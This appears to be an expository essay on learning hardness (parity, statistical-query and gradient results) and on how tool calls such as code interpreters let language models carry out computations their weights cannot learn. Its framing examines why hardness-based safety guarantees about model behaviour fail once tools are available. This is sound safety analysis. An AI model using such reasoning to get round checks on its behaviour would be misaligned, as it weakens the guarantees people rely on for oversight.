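# Tool Use and Learning Hardness: When a Model Must Learn to Decompose Problems Rather Than Compute Answers

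## Learning hardness, chain of thought and tool calls

Developers build large language models by gradient training. They feed examples to a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), measure the error in its output, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this millions of times. Everything the finished network can do unaided comes from this process. If the process cannot produce a certain ability, people who worry about what a model might do can rule that ability out without testing the model. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists such impossibility results among the things that theory could contribute to alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

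### The argument in three lines

In its barest form, a safety argument of this kind runs:

1. The behaviour requires computing a function f.
2. Gradient training cannot learn f.
3. So the trained model lacks the behaviour.

As a harmless example, suppose a shop uses a model to answer customers' mail, and every message carries a twelve-digit order number. The behaviour in question is replying in French when the order number has an odd number of prime factors, and in English otherwise. The rule is easy to follow for small numbers. 1001 is 7 × 11 × 13, which has three factors, so the reply is in French, and 1003 is 17 × 59, which has two, so the reply is in English. With twelve digits, nobody can tell at a glance, and knowing the answer for one number helps little with the next. Let f be the function that takes an order number and returns "odd" or "even". If we assume for this example that gradient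 training cannot teach f to a network, the shop can rule out French replies on this pattern without reading any replies.

The appeal is obvious if a harmful reply replaces the French one. But everything depends on the second line, which requires an f for which someone has shown that training fails. The standard candidate is parity.

### Parity is easy to compute and hard to learn

Learning a function, which means finding a procedure for it from examples of inputs and outputs, can be far harder than computing it with a known procedure. "Learning hardness" refers to cases where a training method needs infeasibly many examples or steps to learn a function, even if the function is easy to compute once known.

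Parity shows the gap clearly. Somebody secretly picks a subset of the positions in a 20-bit string, then labels each string "odd" or "even" by the number of ones at those positions. The parity problem is to predict the labels of new strings from labelled examples. In a five-bit version where the secret positions are 1, 3 and 4, the string 10110 has three ones at those positions, so its label is "odd", while 10010 has two, so its label is "even".

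Anyone who knows the subset can do this with a chain of XORs, an operation that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With 20 positions, the chain needs at most 19 XORs. If the subset is unknown, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, candidates.

A computer could try all of a million candidates, but at 100 bits there are about 10^30, which is too many. A learner then needs some way to tell a promising guess from a poor one, and with parity it has none. Suppose a guess is right about 19 of the 20 positions and wrong only in including position 7. It disagrees with the truth whenever bit 7 is a one, which is half of all strings. The same holds for any two different subsets, because their parities disagree exactly when the positions in only one of them contain an odd number of ones, and that happens for exactly half of all inputs. So the near miss scores 50%, the same as any other wrong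 subset or a coin flip. By contrast, a spam filter with nearly the right weights is right about most mail, and its remaining errors indicate which weights to change.

The LessWrong essay *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* describes this as the lack of an incremental path. Parities over parts of the secret subset are uncorrelated with the parity over the whole subset, so there is no partial solution for further training to improve. The essay compares the learner to a treasure hunter with a "warmer or colder" box that gives a true reading with probability 2^−100 and a random one otherwise.

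### Who finds parity hard

The classical theorem comes from Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*. In his model, the learner submits a condition on an example and its label, such as "bit 3 equals the label", and receives the fraction of examples that meet it, correct to within some tolerance, rather than individual examples. Kearns calculated that for n bits, the variance of the true fraction across secret subsets is at most 1/2^(n+2). The standard deviation is therefore at most 1 in 2,048 at 20 bits and below one part in 10^15 at 100 bits. One could reply to every query with the average over all possible parities and be within tolerance for almost any secret subset, so the learner would find out almost nothing about which subset is correct. To do better, it needs exponentially many queries or an exponentially fine tolerance. The proof does not rely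 on any unproven conjecture about computational complexity.

This matters for neural networks because a gradient is also an average, over examples, of the direction in which each weight should move. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) compared the gradients that a network with fixed weights would receive for each of the 2^d possible parities over d bits. They proved that the variance among these gradients is at most G²/2^d, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. The gradient therefore points in practically the same direction whichever parity is the target. The bound holds for any architecture, so making the network wider or deeper does not avoid the problem. They also trained a network with a hidden layer of 10d units, which is enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount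 of training fell as d grew, and around d = 30 the network made no progress past chance in any reasonable time.

Both results concern a subset that the learner does not know in advance, so they do not rule out that a given method might do well on one particular parity, such as the parity over all the bits. In practice it usually does not. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) proves such a failure for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs (units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise), random Gaussian starting weights, and gradient descent with some random noise in every step. The training objective is 0 for a network that always outputs zero and −1 for one that outputs the parity exactly. For any sufficiently large fixed subset S, containing |S| relevant bits, the objective after training is still within exp(−|S|/18)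 of zero with high probability, unless the number of steps or the width of the network is exponential in |S|. The failure is due to training, since a hidden layer of |S| + 1 units could represent the parity perfectly.

The constants in that theorem are large. With 1,000 hidden units, 3,000 input bits, noise of unit variance and a million steps, its conditions require a subset of roughly 2,200 positions, whereas the 2017 experiment, in a somewhat different set-up, stalled at about 30 bits. The theorem is therefore a better guide to how fast the difficulty grows than to where it begins. The number of relevant bits drives that growth. If only three of the 20 positions matter, there are 1,140 possible subsets, and nothing in these results suggests that this is a serious obstacle.

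### Who finds it easy

An undergraduate with a semester of linear algebra can solve the same problem. The unknowns are s1 to s20, each equal to 1 if its position belongs to the secret subset and 0 if it does not. Each labelled string gives one linear equation in these unknowns, modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination (subtracting equations from one another until each contains a single unknown) recovers the subset. According to the LessWrong essay, 2n examples are plenty. For 20 bits that means 40 strings, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that they fail to determine the subset, and the number of operations grows only as the cube of n.

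The difference arises because elimination combines individual examples exactly, while a statistical-query learner receives only averages, in which the one useful regularity is exponentially faint. But if even a small share of the labels is wrong, the equations contradict one another and plain elimination fails. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* (2000) gave an algorithm for the noisy case that is only slightly faster than exponential, and a recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), still treats noisy parity as a central benchmark for hard learning problems. Parity is therefore easy for elimination on clean examples but hard for gradient and statistical-query learners as the number of relevant bits grows.

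Even the second claim needs qualifying before it can serve as line two of a safety argument. Real training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of actual examples rather than the exact average. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 result does not prove that SGD fails on parity, since a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the subset from gradients on a list of random inputs. Shoshani and Shamir mention work in which SGD does learn any parity, given a network and starting weights contrived so that the network in effect carries out Gaussian elimination. Nobody trains language models that way, but the result means that "gradient training cannot learn f" is always a statement about a particular method, kind of network and starting point. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also note that an appropriate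 recurrent network, which takes in the bits one at a time, can solve the parity over all the bits.

A family of functions can also be hard to learn without every member being hard. *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), a survey, shows that decision trees and finite automata are also hard for statistical-query learners because these families contain many parities. ReLU networks are hard for the same reason. But *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) stresses that such a result guarantees only that the family contains some hard target, and gradient descent may learn most of the others efficiently. A safety argument is about one specific function f, so showing that f belongs to a family with hard members is not enough. The theorems about parity do not carry over to the prime factors of order numbers unless someone proves the connection.

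### How language models come to work in steps

All of these results concern a learner that gets only inputs and final labels. Language models get much more than that, and they rarely have to produce an answer in a single step.

Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting pretrained model is called the base model, and reinforcement learning later starts from it. The base model already has some skills in a rough form. Given a sum written as in a school textbook, it may well continue with a worked solution, because worked solutions often follow sums in its training text, but it may also just write a wrong number.

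A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use the text as a scratchpad. To find the parity of the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, for example, a model can write the running parity after each bit, which gives 1, 1, 0, 1. The last value is the answer, and each step takes at most one XOR. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) treat a chain of thought as a sequence of simple tasks, each of which adds one token based on the text so far. They illustrate this with long addition.

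Developers can teach a model to write useful intermediate steps by including such steps in its training data along with the final answers. This is called step supervision. For example, an addition problem in the training data might have its column sums and carries written out. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, cite an experiment on adding eight-digit numbers in which accuracy was above 99% with intermediate calculations in the training data and about 35% without them. They also prove that step supervision makes parity learnable by gradient training.

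The alternative is an outcome reward, a training signal that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program called a verifier checks each final answer, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. For 47 + 38, an attempt that forgets to carry the one and answers 75 earns no reward. An attempt that carries correctly and answers 85 earns the reward, but so does one that reaches 85 through two mistakes that cancel. Barzilai and colleagues point out that the verifier does not identify which intermediate choices led to the success. The method also has to start from what the base model already does some of the time, because it can reward only attempts that the model produces.

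This is consistent with the theorems on parity, but it somewhat weakens the case for treating them as a limit on language models. According to the LessWrong essay, the impossibility result places no limit on a model's mathematical ability. Gradient steps on labelled bit strings will not teach a network the secret subset, but a model whose training text included a lot of mathematics might recognise the problem and reason its way to the subset.

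### Tool calls

In a chain of thought, the network carries out every step itself. A tool call is text the model emits to have an outside program, such as a code interpreter, solver or search engine, carry out a step instead. The developers fix a format for such calls and describe the available tools in the model's input. When the model's output contains text in that format, the surrounding software stops the model, runs the program, adds the result to the model's context (the text it uses to produce the next token) and lets the model continue. UK AISI's agenda takes it as given that state-of-the-art systems already call other models and execute code.

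Suppose the shop's model has a Python interpreter. When a message arrives, the model copies the twelve-digit order number into a line of code that factors it and counts the factors. Even trying every possible divisor up to the square root takes at most a million divisions, so the interpreter returns the count in well under a second. The count is 3, and the model replies in French.

No part of the network factored anything. Training only had to teach the model to write that line of code with the right number in it, and to choose the language by the result. The assumption that gradient training cannot get f into the weights still holds, yet the model replies in French in exactly the pattern that the argument ruled out. Some other premise of the safety argument must therefore fail when f is available from a tool.

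## What a model still has to learn when a tool does the computing

The premise that the behaviour requires computing f fails when the model has an interpreter. Something has to compute f for the French replies to go to the right messages, but it need not be the network. Theorems about gradient training only concern what training can put into a network's weights, so they are relevant only if the weights have to compute f. Here the interpreter can compute it instead.

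### The outsourcing argument

Spelled out, the reasoning that gets the model around the hardness of f runs:

1. The tool computes f correctly.
2. The model can state the call, which means writing the text that makes the tool compute f on the right input.
3. The tool's answer enters the model's context.
4. So the weights need only a calling policy, a rule for when to call which tool, with what input, and what to do with the answer.

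Whether the tool computes f depends only on the software, so anyone can check it without the model. Trial division works for twelve-digit order numbers, but would not work if the shop used 600-digit numbers with two huge prime factors, which no publicly known program can factor in a reasonable time.

Most of the remaining difficulty is in writing the call. If the shop supplies a ready-made tool that counts prime factors, the model only has to write the tool's name and copy twelve digits. If the shop supplies only Python, the model has to write the factoring code, so it must have learned a procedure for f even though it never carries the procedure out. In both cases it also has to identify f as the function to compute. That is easy if someone has given it the rule about French replies, but not in hidden-subset problems such as parity, where nobody has specified the function that produces the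 labels.

The software around the model is designed to put the tool's answer in the context. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) defines a tool as a mapping from a command to an observation. The command can be any string of text, and the observation is another string that may depend on what the tool has in its memory at that moment. The definition also excludes commands, observations and thinking text from the evaluation, so only the rest of the output counts. Similarly, the shop's customers see a French reply and cannot tell whether the weights or an interpreter counted the factors.

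*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) traces this division of labour to program-aided language models (PAL; Gao et al., 2023), a method in which a model writes a program for a problem and an interpreter runs it. Program of Thoughts, a prompting method from the same period, uses the same idea. Toolformer (Schick et al., 2023) is part of the work that extended it to calculators and search engines.

Some tools do not expand what a network can compute in principle. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) considers recurrent networks whose numbers have limited precision. If a tool has finite memory and a finite set of commands and replies, a suitable network can have the whole tool built in. A single tool with an unbounded memory tape, however, is enough to make such a network Turing complete, meaning that it can run any program. A tool that adds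 nothing to what networks can represent can still remove a difficulty in learning, because a network that could contain the tool may never acquire it from training. For example, a network may never learn to compute parity over a large subset, although keeping a running parity takes only one bit of memory.

### Masking the tool's answer

In ordinary next-token training, every token of the text contributes to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose the shop's developers trained on transcripts containing the customer's message, the model's code, the interpreter's "3" and the French reply. Part of the gradient would then push the network to predict the "3" before seeing it. To do that, the network would have to compute the number of prime factors itself, and we have assumed that attempts to train f into the weights fail.

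Developers commonly avoid this by masking the tool's output. They keep it in the context but leave its tokens out of the loss. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, mention Search-R1, which trains models to use a search engine and masks the retrieved text to keep training stable.

With the mask in place, the network is trained to produce only the call and the reply. The "3" is input, like the order number in the customer's message. Gradients still affect how the network uses the "3", since the choice between French and English depends on it, but they don't train the network to predict it.

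### A hash function and a token budget

Lin and Xu offer two proofs that a tool extends what a language model can do. They start from a result that Wu and colleagues call the "invisible leash", which is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards cannot produce a solution to which the base model gives probability zero. The training only shifts probability among texts that the base model could already write. Lin and Xu argue that a tool removes this limit.

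The first proof uses a random oracle, an idealised hash function H that returns m random bits for every new input and returns the same bits if the input comes up again. Take a problem whose solution has to contain H(x). A model with access to H can call it, while a text-only model can do no better than guess m bits, which succeeds with probability 2^−m. If both systems use the same underlying network, then for any solution text that contains H(x),

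P(text-only model writes it) = P(model with tool writes it) × 2^−m.

Suppose the model with the tool writes the solution half the time and m is 256, the output length of the hash function SHA-256. The text-only model then writes it with a probability of about 4 × 10^−78. Lin and Xu define a model's empirical support as the set of texts that it writes with probability at least ε, a chosen threshold. For any ε between those two probabilities, the solution is in the empirical support of the model with the tool but not in that of the text-only model. The definition needs a threshold because 2^−m is never zero.

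The shop's f returns a single bit, "odd" or "even", so m is 1, and a text-only model that guesses will pick the right language for about half of all messages. The probability of guessing right 20 times in a row is one in 1,048,576. The two models therefore differ in their pattern of replies over many messages, and a single French reply could come from either.

Unlike a random oracle, a real hash function has a public algorithm, so a text-only model with a long enough chain of thought could in principle compute SHA-256 step by step. Lin and Xu raise this possibility, and their second proof deals with it by counting tokens. They group solutions by algorithm, and say that an algorithm is within a model's feasible support if the model has some chance of writing it out within a budget of B tokens. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of Python, whereas writing out each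 check in text takes at least ten million. For any budget, there is a problem size at which the program still fits but the written-out checks do not.

Factoring one of the shop's order numbers by trial division takes up to a million steps. Even at one token per step, a model working in text could need a million tokens, about sixty times the 16,384 that Lin and Xu allow for a response in their main experiments. Cleverer ways to factor by hand also fail once the numbers are large enough.

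Lin and Xu's example of solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns is less convincing. They compare one line of Python, which they count as a constant number of tokens, with writing out Gaussian elimination. But their definition of cost includes the prompt, and a prompt that lists the coefficients contains a million numbers. The tool saves the model from writing the elimination steps but not from reading the coefficients. The token count is constant only if the problem is short to state, like a twelve-digit number, or if the data is in a file that the model never has to read, a case they treat informally in an appendix.

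### Competition problems with and without Python

To test whether this matters in practice, Lin and Xu gave a Python interpreter to Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and trained it by reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems. They compared it with plain Qwen3-8B working in text. The test problems came from two years of the AIME, an American school competition, and from the 512 hardest automatically gradable problems in a collection called Omni-MATH. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. With k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy, and with a large k it indicates which problems the model can solve at all.

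| Problems | With Python, k = 1 | Text only, k = 1 | With Python, k = 256 | Text only, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 78.3% | 63.3% | 96.7% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.4% | 51.8% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Omni-MATH, hardest 512 | 51.3% | 35.9% | 82.0% | 68.4% |

At k = 256, 15.4% of the Omni-MATH problems were solvable only with the tool and 1.8% only without it. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so its gaps at k = 256 are two problems in 2024 and three in 2025. The Omni-MATH figures therefore deserve more weight.

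The two models differ in training as well as in access to Python, because only the model with Python had reinforcement learning. Some of the gap at k = 1 is probably due to that training. This is less of a concern at k = 256, since earlier work that Lin and Xu cite found that reinforcement learning on text alone often makes a model do worse than its own base model when both get many attempts. It would still have been better to include the text-only model that they trained with reinforcement learning, which appears in their accuracy curves but not in the pass@k results.

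The interpreter helps even on problems that don't call for much calculation. To test whether the gain depended on calculation, Lin and Xu had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score each Omni-MATH problem for "algorithmic friendliness", from 1 (computation is no use, for instance because the problem asks for a formal proof) to 5 (a textbook algorithm solves the problem directly). Most problems fell in the middle. The model with Python had its largest lead over the model without it on problems scored 4 to 5, as expected, but it was still ahead by about 9 percentage points at k = 256 on problems scored 1 to 2.5.

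The sample solutions give some idea of why. One problem concerns a polygon inscribed in a circle of radius a + b, with m sides of length a and n sides of length b, and asks for how many pairs (m, n) up to 100 such a polygon exists. The model first reduced the geometry to a single equation:

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

The model then wrote a program that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution, and gave the program's count, 940, as its answer. Python ran the tests but would not have produced the equation. In another solution, the model used short snippets of code to try out a conjecture before proving it by algebra. This is useful even for quite abstract problems, but the model still has to decide what is worth trying.

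Lin and Xu also tried to directly train their model to call Python earlier, because it tended to reason in text for a long time and call Python near the end. Adding a bonus for early calls to the reward made training collapse, but a smaller, capped adjustment at a later stage of the calculation worked. The first call moved from around token 4,000 to around token 1,000, and the average number of rounds of code per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed the same.

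### Both proofs take the right call as given

The hash-function proof by Lin and Xu assumes that the model with the tool has a non-negligible probability of writing the whole solution, including a correct call to H. If that probability were 10^−17, the text-only model would do even worse, but nobody would ever see either model succeed. The token-budget proof only requires a probability above zero. Language models give practically every string of tokens some tiny probability, so a program that a model would write once in 10^17 attempts is within its feasible support.

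The proofs therefore establish what a model with a tool can do, but not whether training will teach it to do so. The invisible leash also applies to tool calls. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a good call only if the model sometimes makes it, because without the call, the model doesn't receive the tool's answer.

For the shop, reachability alone is enough to invalidate the guarantee, but it doesn't show that the model will behave this way. Finding that out would require checking whether its training leads it to make those calls.

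### Memorising sums and looking up facts

Two further theorems compare what the weights have to store with and without a tool. In *T1*, Kang and colleagues study small models that check whether an equation a + b = c is true, where a and b range from 0 to M − 1. They measure memorisation by mutual information, here the number of bits the trained weights carry about the particular training examples. They claim that any learner with almost no error has to memorise at least on the order of M³ bits without a tool, but zero bits with a tool that checks sums.

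The M³ bound makes sense for a learner that stores sums as separate facts, and the proof in the appendix does refer to a model that "directly memorizes" them. But a network with a correct adding circuit in its weights would also make no errors, and it would carry no information about which examples it had seen. The zero follows from Kang and colleagues' assumption that the model and the tool together already return the right verdict for every equation, which leaves nothing to memorise. They describe the analysis as a conceptual illustration in an idealised setting, which seems fair.

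Kang and colleagues' experiments are more informative about tool calling. They asked Llama models with one billion and three billion weights to verify calculations with three to ten three-digit numbers. The smaller model got much worse as the calculations grew longer, while the larger one did not. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the drop. For competition-style problems, they trained the small models on checking code written by a larger model, GPT-4o mini, rather than leaving them to discover suitable checks. The checks helped most with problems of medium difficulty. Results got slightly worse on the hardest level and in geometry, which Kang and colleagues attribute to limits of the tool-based check.

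Looking up facts is a clearer case, because nobody can derive a stranger's birthplace from a rule. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat et al., 2025) compares in-weight learning, where a model memorises facts, with in-tool learning, where it learns to query a database. A model without a database needs at least enough weights to hold all the facts. In the paper's synthetic data, each person has a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). Specifying one person's facts therefore takes log2(7 × 16,800 × 213 × 100), or about 31 bits. The paper cites an empirical estimate that language models store around 2 bits per weight, which gives roughly 16 weights per person and 16 million for a million people.

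Houliston and colleagues construct a transformer with at most eight layers that answers questions about people by querying a database. It recognises which attribute the question is about, writes the fixed opening of the query, copies the person's name into it, and copies the returned value into the answer. Its size depends only on the number of attributes, not the number of people. Like Lin and Xu's proofs, the construction shows that suitable weights exist. Houliston and colleagues say explicitly that it does not account for how hard those weights are to find by training.

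In training experiments, small networks with access to a database still memorised the facts when there were up to about 1,000 of them, and did badly on databases they had not seen before. Above that number, they learned the general form of a query, their accuracy on new databases rose sharply, and the number of weights they needed stopped growing. Larger pretrained models learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps if the set of facts was large enough to make querying worthwhile.

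This is direct evidence that gradient training can quickly teach a calling policy, but this policy is about the easiest there is, with one tool, one call per question and a fixed query template. In a talk on the paper, Odonnat (2026) lists Python interpreters, internet access and complex agents among future extensions.

### Ten calls from fifty tools

The number of possible call sequences grows with the number of tools and the number of calls. If a task requires ten calls in a fixed order, each to one of fifty tools, and we assume for now that the inputs are given, there are 50^10 possible sequences, or about 10^17. Specifying one of them takes log2(50^10), or about 56 bits, which is as much as seven characters of ordinary text.

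This is very little information, and a modest number of examples can supply it. Let an example be a problem with its correct answer, so that we can run any sequence of calls on the problem and see if it gives that answer. Consider a bad sequence, one that fails on more than 5% of problems. The chance that it nevertheless passes n random examples is at most 0.95^n, which is less than e^(−0.05n). Since there are at most 50^10 bad sequences, the chance that even one of them passes every example is below 50^10 × e^(−0.05n). To bring this down to 5%, we need

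n ≥ (ln 50^10 + ln 20) / 0.05 = (39.1 + 3.0) / 0.05 ≈ 842.

If a sequence fits about 850 examples, we can be 95% confident that it is right on at least 95% of new problems. This follows from the standard bound in learning theory for a finite class of hypotheses.

The bound doesn't show how to find a sequence that fits. A computer checking a million sequences per second would take about 3,100 years to try them all. If only one sequence works, a model that picked its tools at random and was rewarded only for correct final answers would almost certainly never receive a reward.

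If each call must also use one of 20 possible inputs, there are 1,000 options per call and 10^30 possible sequences. The number of examples needed rises only to about 1,440, but the search becomes ten trillion times longer. A parity problem with 100 bits requires almost exactly as many examples and a search of almost the same size. A model that hands the computation to tools can therefore still face a search as large as the one that makes parity hard to learn.

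The difficulty of the search depends on more than its size, because a model rarely starts from nothing. If pretraining has given it an even chance of choosing the right tool at each of the ten steps, it gets the whole sequence right about once in 1,024 attempts, which is frequent enough for it to learn from the rewards. Intermediate feedback helps even more. A learner told after each call whether it was right could try the fifty tools one at a time at every step, and would need at most 500 trials instead of 10^17. A reward for the final answer provides this feedback only under certain conditions, and for parity it provides none.

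## Which kinds of difficulty a tool removes and which it leaves

A tool carries out the steps a model requests, so it only helps with difficulties that the model can turn into requests. It is therefore useful to separate two parts of solving a problem, execution and identification. Execution is carrying out a procedure that someone has already specified, such as counting the prime factors of an order number. Identification is finding out which procedure the problem calls for, or the value of a hidden parameter in it. The shop's model faces an identification problem if nobody tells it the rule about French replies and it has to work out from old mail that the language depends on prime factors. Python can factor every order number in the archive, but only after the model writes code to do so.

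Parity is a good test of this distinction because small changes in what the model receives turn the same function from one kind of problem into the other.

### A subset stated in the prompt

Suppose the prompt gives a 20-bit string and the relevant positions, which are 2, 3, 7, 11 and 16. The model has a tool that XORs two bits. It calls the tool on bits 2 and 3, then on the result and bit 7, and so on, reaching the answer after four calls. To do this for any stated subset, it has to learn to copy the right bits into the calls and carry each result forward. With a code interpreter, one line of Python replaces all four calls.

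The theorems on learning parity don't apply here because they concern a learner that doesn't know the subset. The only difficulty is executing the computation, and the tool removes it.

### A subset that exists only in the training labels

Now suppose the developers train the model on labelled strings and never state the subset. The model still has the XOR tool, but after training it sees only a new string and must give its label.

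Barzilai and colleagues analyse a problem of almost exactly this form. Their model reads the string from left to right and, at each bit, chooses either to combine the bit with the running parity or to leave the parity unchanged. Both operations work perfectly from the start, so the model only has to learn which one to use at each position. For 20 bits, that means 20 two-way choices, or 1,048,576 possible sequences, one for each subset. Choosing the operations is therefore the same problem as finding the subset, and a reward for correct final answers gives only an exponentially small signal about each choice.

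A more powerful tool would not help either, because the learner lacks information about the subset. Kearns's theorem limits the number and precision of a learner's queries about the data but allows unlimited computation between queries, so it already covers a learner with an XOR tool or even a supercomputer.

A code interpreter could solve the equations by Gaussian elimination in a fraction of a second if it had access to the training examples. But a tool that runs while the model is in use can access only the text of the call and whatever files, databases or websites the developers have connected, and these normally don't include the training set.

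### Labelled strings that the tool can read

The problem becomes easy if the labelled strings are in the prompt or in a file the interpreter can open. With no wrong labels, elimination determines a 20-bit subset 29% of the time from 20 random strings and 97% of the time from 25. The model has to recognise that the labels are a parity and call a solver, but it doesn't need to store any particular subset in its weights.

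The same 25 strings would be of almost no use as training data, because gradient training normally processes each one separately instead of adding them together, as Kim and Suzuki note in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024). Learning to carry out elimination on examples in context also seems to be difficult for a network, and a solver makes it unnecessary. *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs* (2023) reports that transformers and other architectures made no progress when trained to solve parity problems from labelled examples in the input, even when only two of ten bits mattered. An ordinary feedforward network trained by gradient descent on the same number of examples solved that small case almost perfectly.

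*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a larger version, with 100-bit strings and a secret subset of ten bits, chosen from about 1.7 × 10^13 possible subsets. The prompt contained 100 labelled strings and an instruction to write a concise Python function that fits them, without mentioning parity. The model proposed up to five programs, and a separate set of 100 labelled strings was used to pick the best one. The table compares this with other ways of using labelled strings.

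| Method | Labelled strings | Accuracy on new strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking writes a program, with tools | 200 | 100% |
| GPT-5-Thinking writes a program, without tools | 200 | 50.4% |
| GPT-5-Thinking predicts each label directly, with tools | 200 | 79% |
| AIDE-ML, an agent that builds classifiers, using GPT-5-Thinking with tools | 200 | 49.2% |
| Small language model trained from scratch by gradient descent | 100,000 | 50.7% |

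The small model in the last row got almost every training label right but did no better than chance on new strings. This is much better evidence of hardness than the theorem Singhal and colleagues prove for the same problem. The theorem says that gradient descent needs at least on the order of √N/2^b examples, where N is the number of possible subsets and b is the number of bits of precision in each gradient value. Here √N is about four million and 2^b is about four billion for 32-bit numbers, so the bound is far below one example.

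AIDE-ML had the same underlying model and could also run code, but it searches over standard machine-learning workflows and returns a trained classifier. In effect, it gave the parity problem back to the kind of learner that fails on it, so access to an interpreter was not enough by itself. Singhal and colleagues conclude that tools help when the model uses them to search for a program.

The number of examples still matters. In a separate comparison, the program-writing method fell to 49.3% with only ten labelled strings. This was inevitable, since ten labels carry at most ten bits of information and identifying one of the subsets takes 44.

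### Recognising the rule

When the data is available, a known procedure can find the subset, so the model can leave that computation to a tool. The model still has to identify the type of problem. GPT-5-Thinking could do this for parity, presumably because parity is common in its training text.

Singhal and colleagues tested other rules, again with 200 examples and tools. Accuracy was 100% when the label depended on whether a 100-digit number was prime, but fell to 80.6% when it depended on whether the number plus 47 was prime, although the extra step is a single addition. When the label was the parity of the bits in the string's SHA-256 hash, accuracy was 50.1%, and every other method they tried was also close to chance.

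A program for the hash rule takes a few lines and runs instantly. If the model had proposed it, the separate set of labelled strings would have confirmed it at once. But the labels look random to anyone who hasn't already guessed the rule, so they give the model no clue to it. The only difficulty is identifying the rule, and the interpreter can only test the model's guesses.

Such a problem is more serious the less likely the model is to guess right. If one proposal in ten is a good program, the model needs 29 proposals for a 95% chance of at least one good program. If only one in a trillion is good, it needs about three trillion. Singhal and colleagues use the term "proposal mass" for the probability that a fresh proposal has low error, and they expect it to shrink as programs get longer or less like the pretraining data.

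### Wrong labels

With noisy labels, a parity problem can be out of reach for the tool as well. Suppose that every label is wrong with probability 1/4. Elimination works by adding examples together, and the errors add up too. In *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is right with probability

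1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2.

For η = 1/4, a sum of two labels is right 62.5% of the time, and a sum of ten is right 50.05% of the time. Plain elimination on long strings needs sums of many examples, so its output is practically random.

Their algorithm collects far more examples than elimination needs, so that it can build the sums it needs from only a few of them. It divides the bits into blocks and looks for pairs of examples that agree on a whole block. Adding such a pair makes that block zero. For 20 bits in two blocks of ten, about 2,000 examples are enough to make sums of just two examples in which the second block is zero. One of these sums may have a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, in which case its label correctly shows whether position 1 is in the subset 62.5% of the time. Repeating this with new examples and taking a majority vote makes the answer reliable, and the same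 method works for the other positions.

For 20 bits, though, a tool can use brute force, comparing all 1,048,576 subsets with 300 labelled strings. The right subset agrees with about 225 of the labels, and there is less than a 1% chance that any wrong one agrees with 200 or more. Noise is also manageable for longer strings when few positions matter, since a secret subset of three positions out of 100 leaves only 161,700 candidates to check.

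Even 100 relevant bits may be feasible. A program can pick 100 independent examples, run elimination as if all their labels were right, test the resulting subset on fresh examples, and repeat until one fits. If 1% of labels are wrong, all 100 are right in 37% of attempts. If 25% are wrong, this happens about once in 3 × 10^12 attempts, which would take 36 days at a million attempts per second. With 300 bits and the same 25% error rate, it would take about 3 × 10^37 attempts. The block method would do better, but with five blocks of 60 bits, a single pass needs about 6 × 10^18 labelled examples.

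Nobody has proved that noisy parity has no fast algorithm. Mao (2026), in *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, describes the problem as widely conjectured to be hard, even when the share of wrong labels is only about 1/√n for n bits, and adds that the best known algorithms are still far from polynomial time. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumes that noisy parity is hard and derives the hardness of another learning problem from it. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) gives the best known running time as n^(ck) when k of the n bits are relevant, where c is a constant below 1, so the exponent still grows in proportion to k.

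This is much harder to overcome than noise-free parity, because when hundreds of positions matter, no known program can find the subset even when given all the data.

### Computing a hash and inverting it

Cryptographic hashes show a similar divide without any learning from examples. Computing SHA-256 takes one tool call, as in the first proof by Lin and Xu. Inverting it means finding an input that produces a given hash value. The model can specify this task with a short loop that tries candidate inputs until one matches, but for an unpredictable input the tool needs on the order of 2^256, or 10^77, attempts.

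One could call this identification, since the input is a hidden parameter, or execution, since the loop is fully specified. Either way, no known tool can do it in a feasible time. As with noisy parity, no one has proved that a shortcut is impossible, but decades of attempts to find one have failed.

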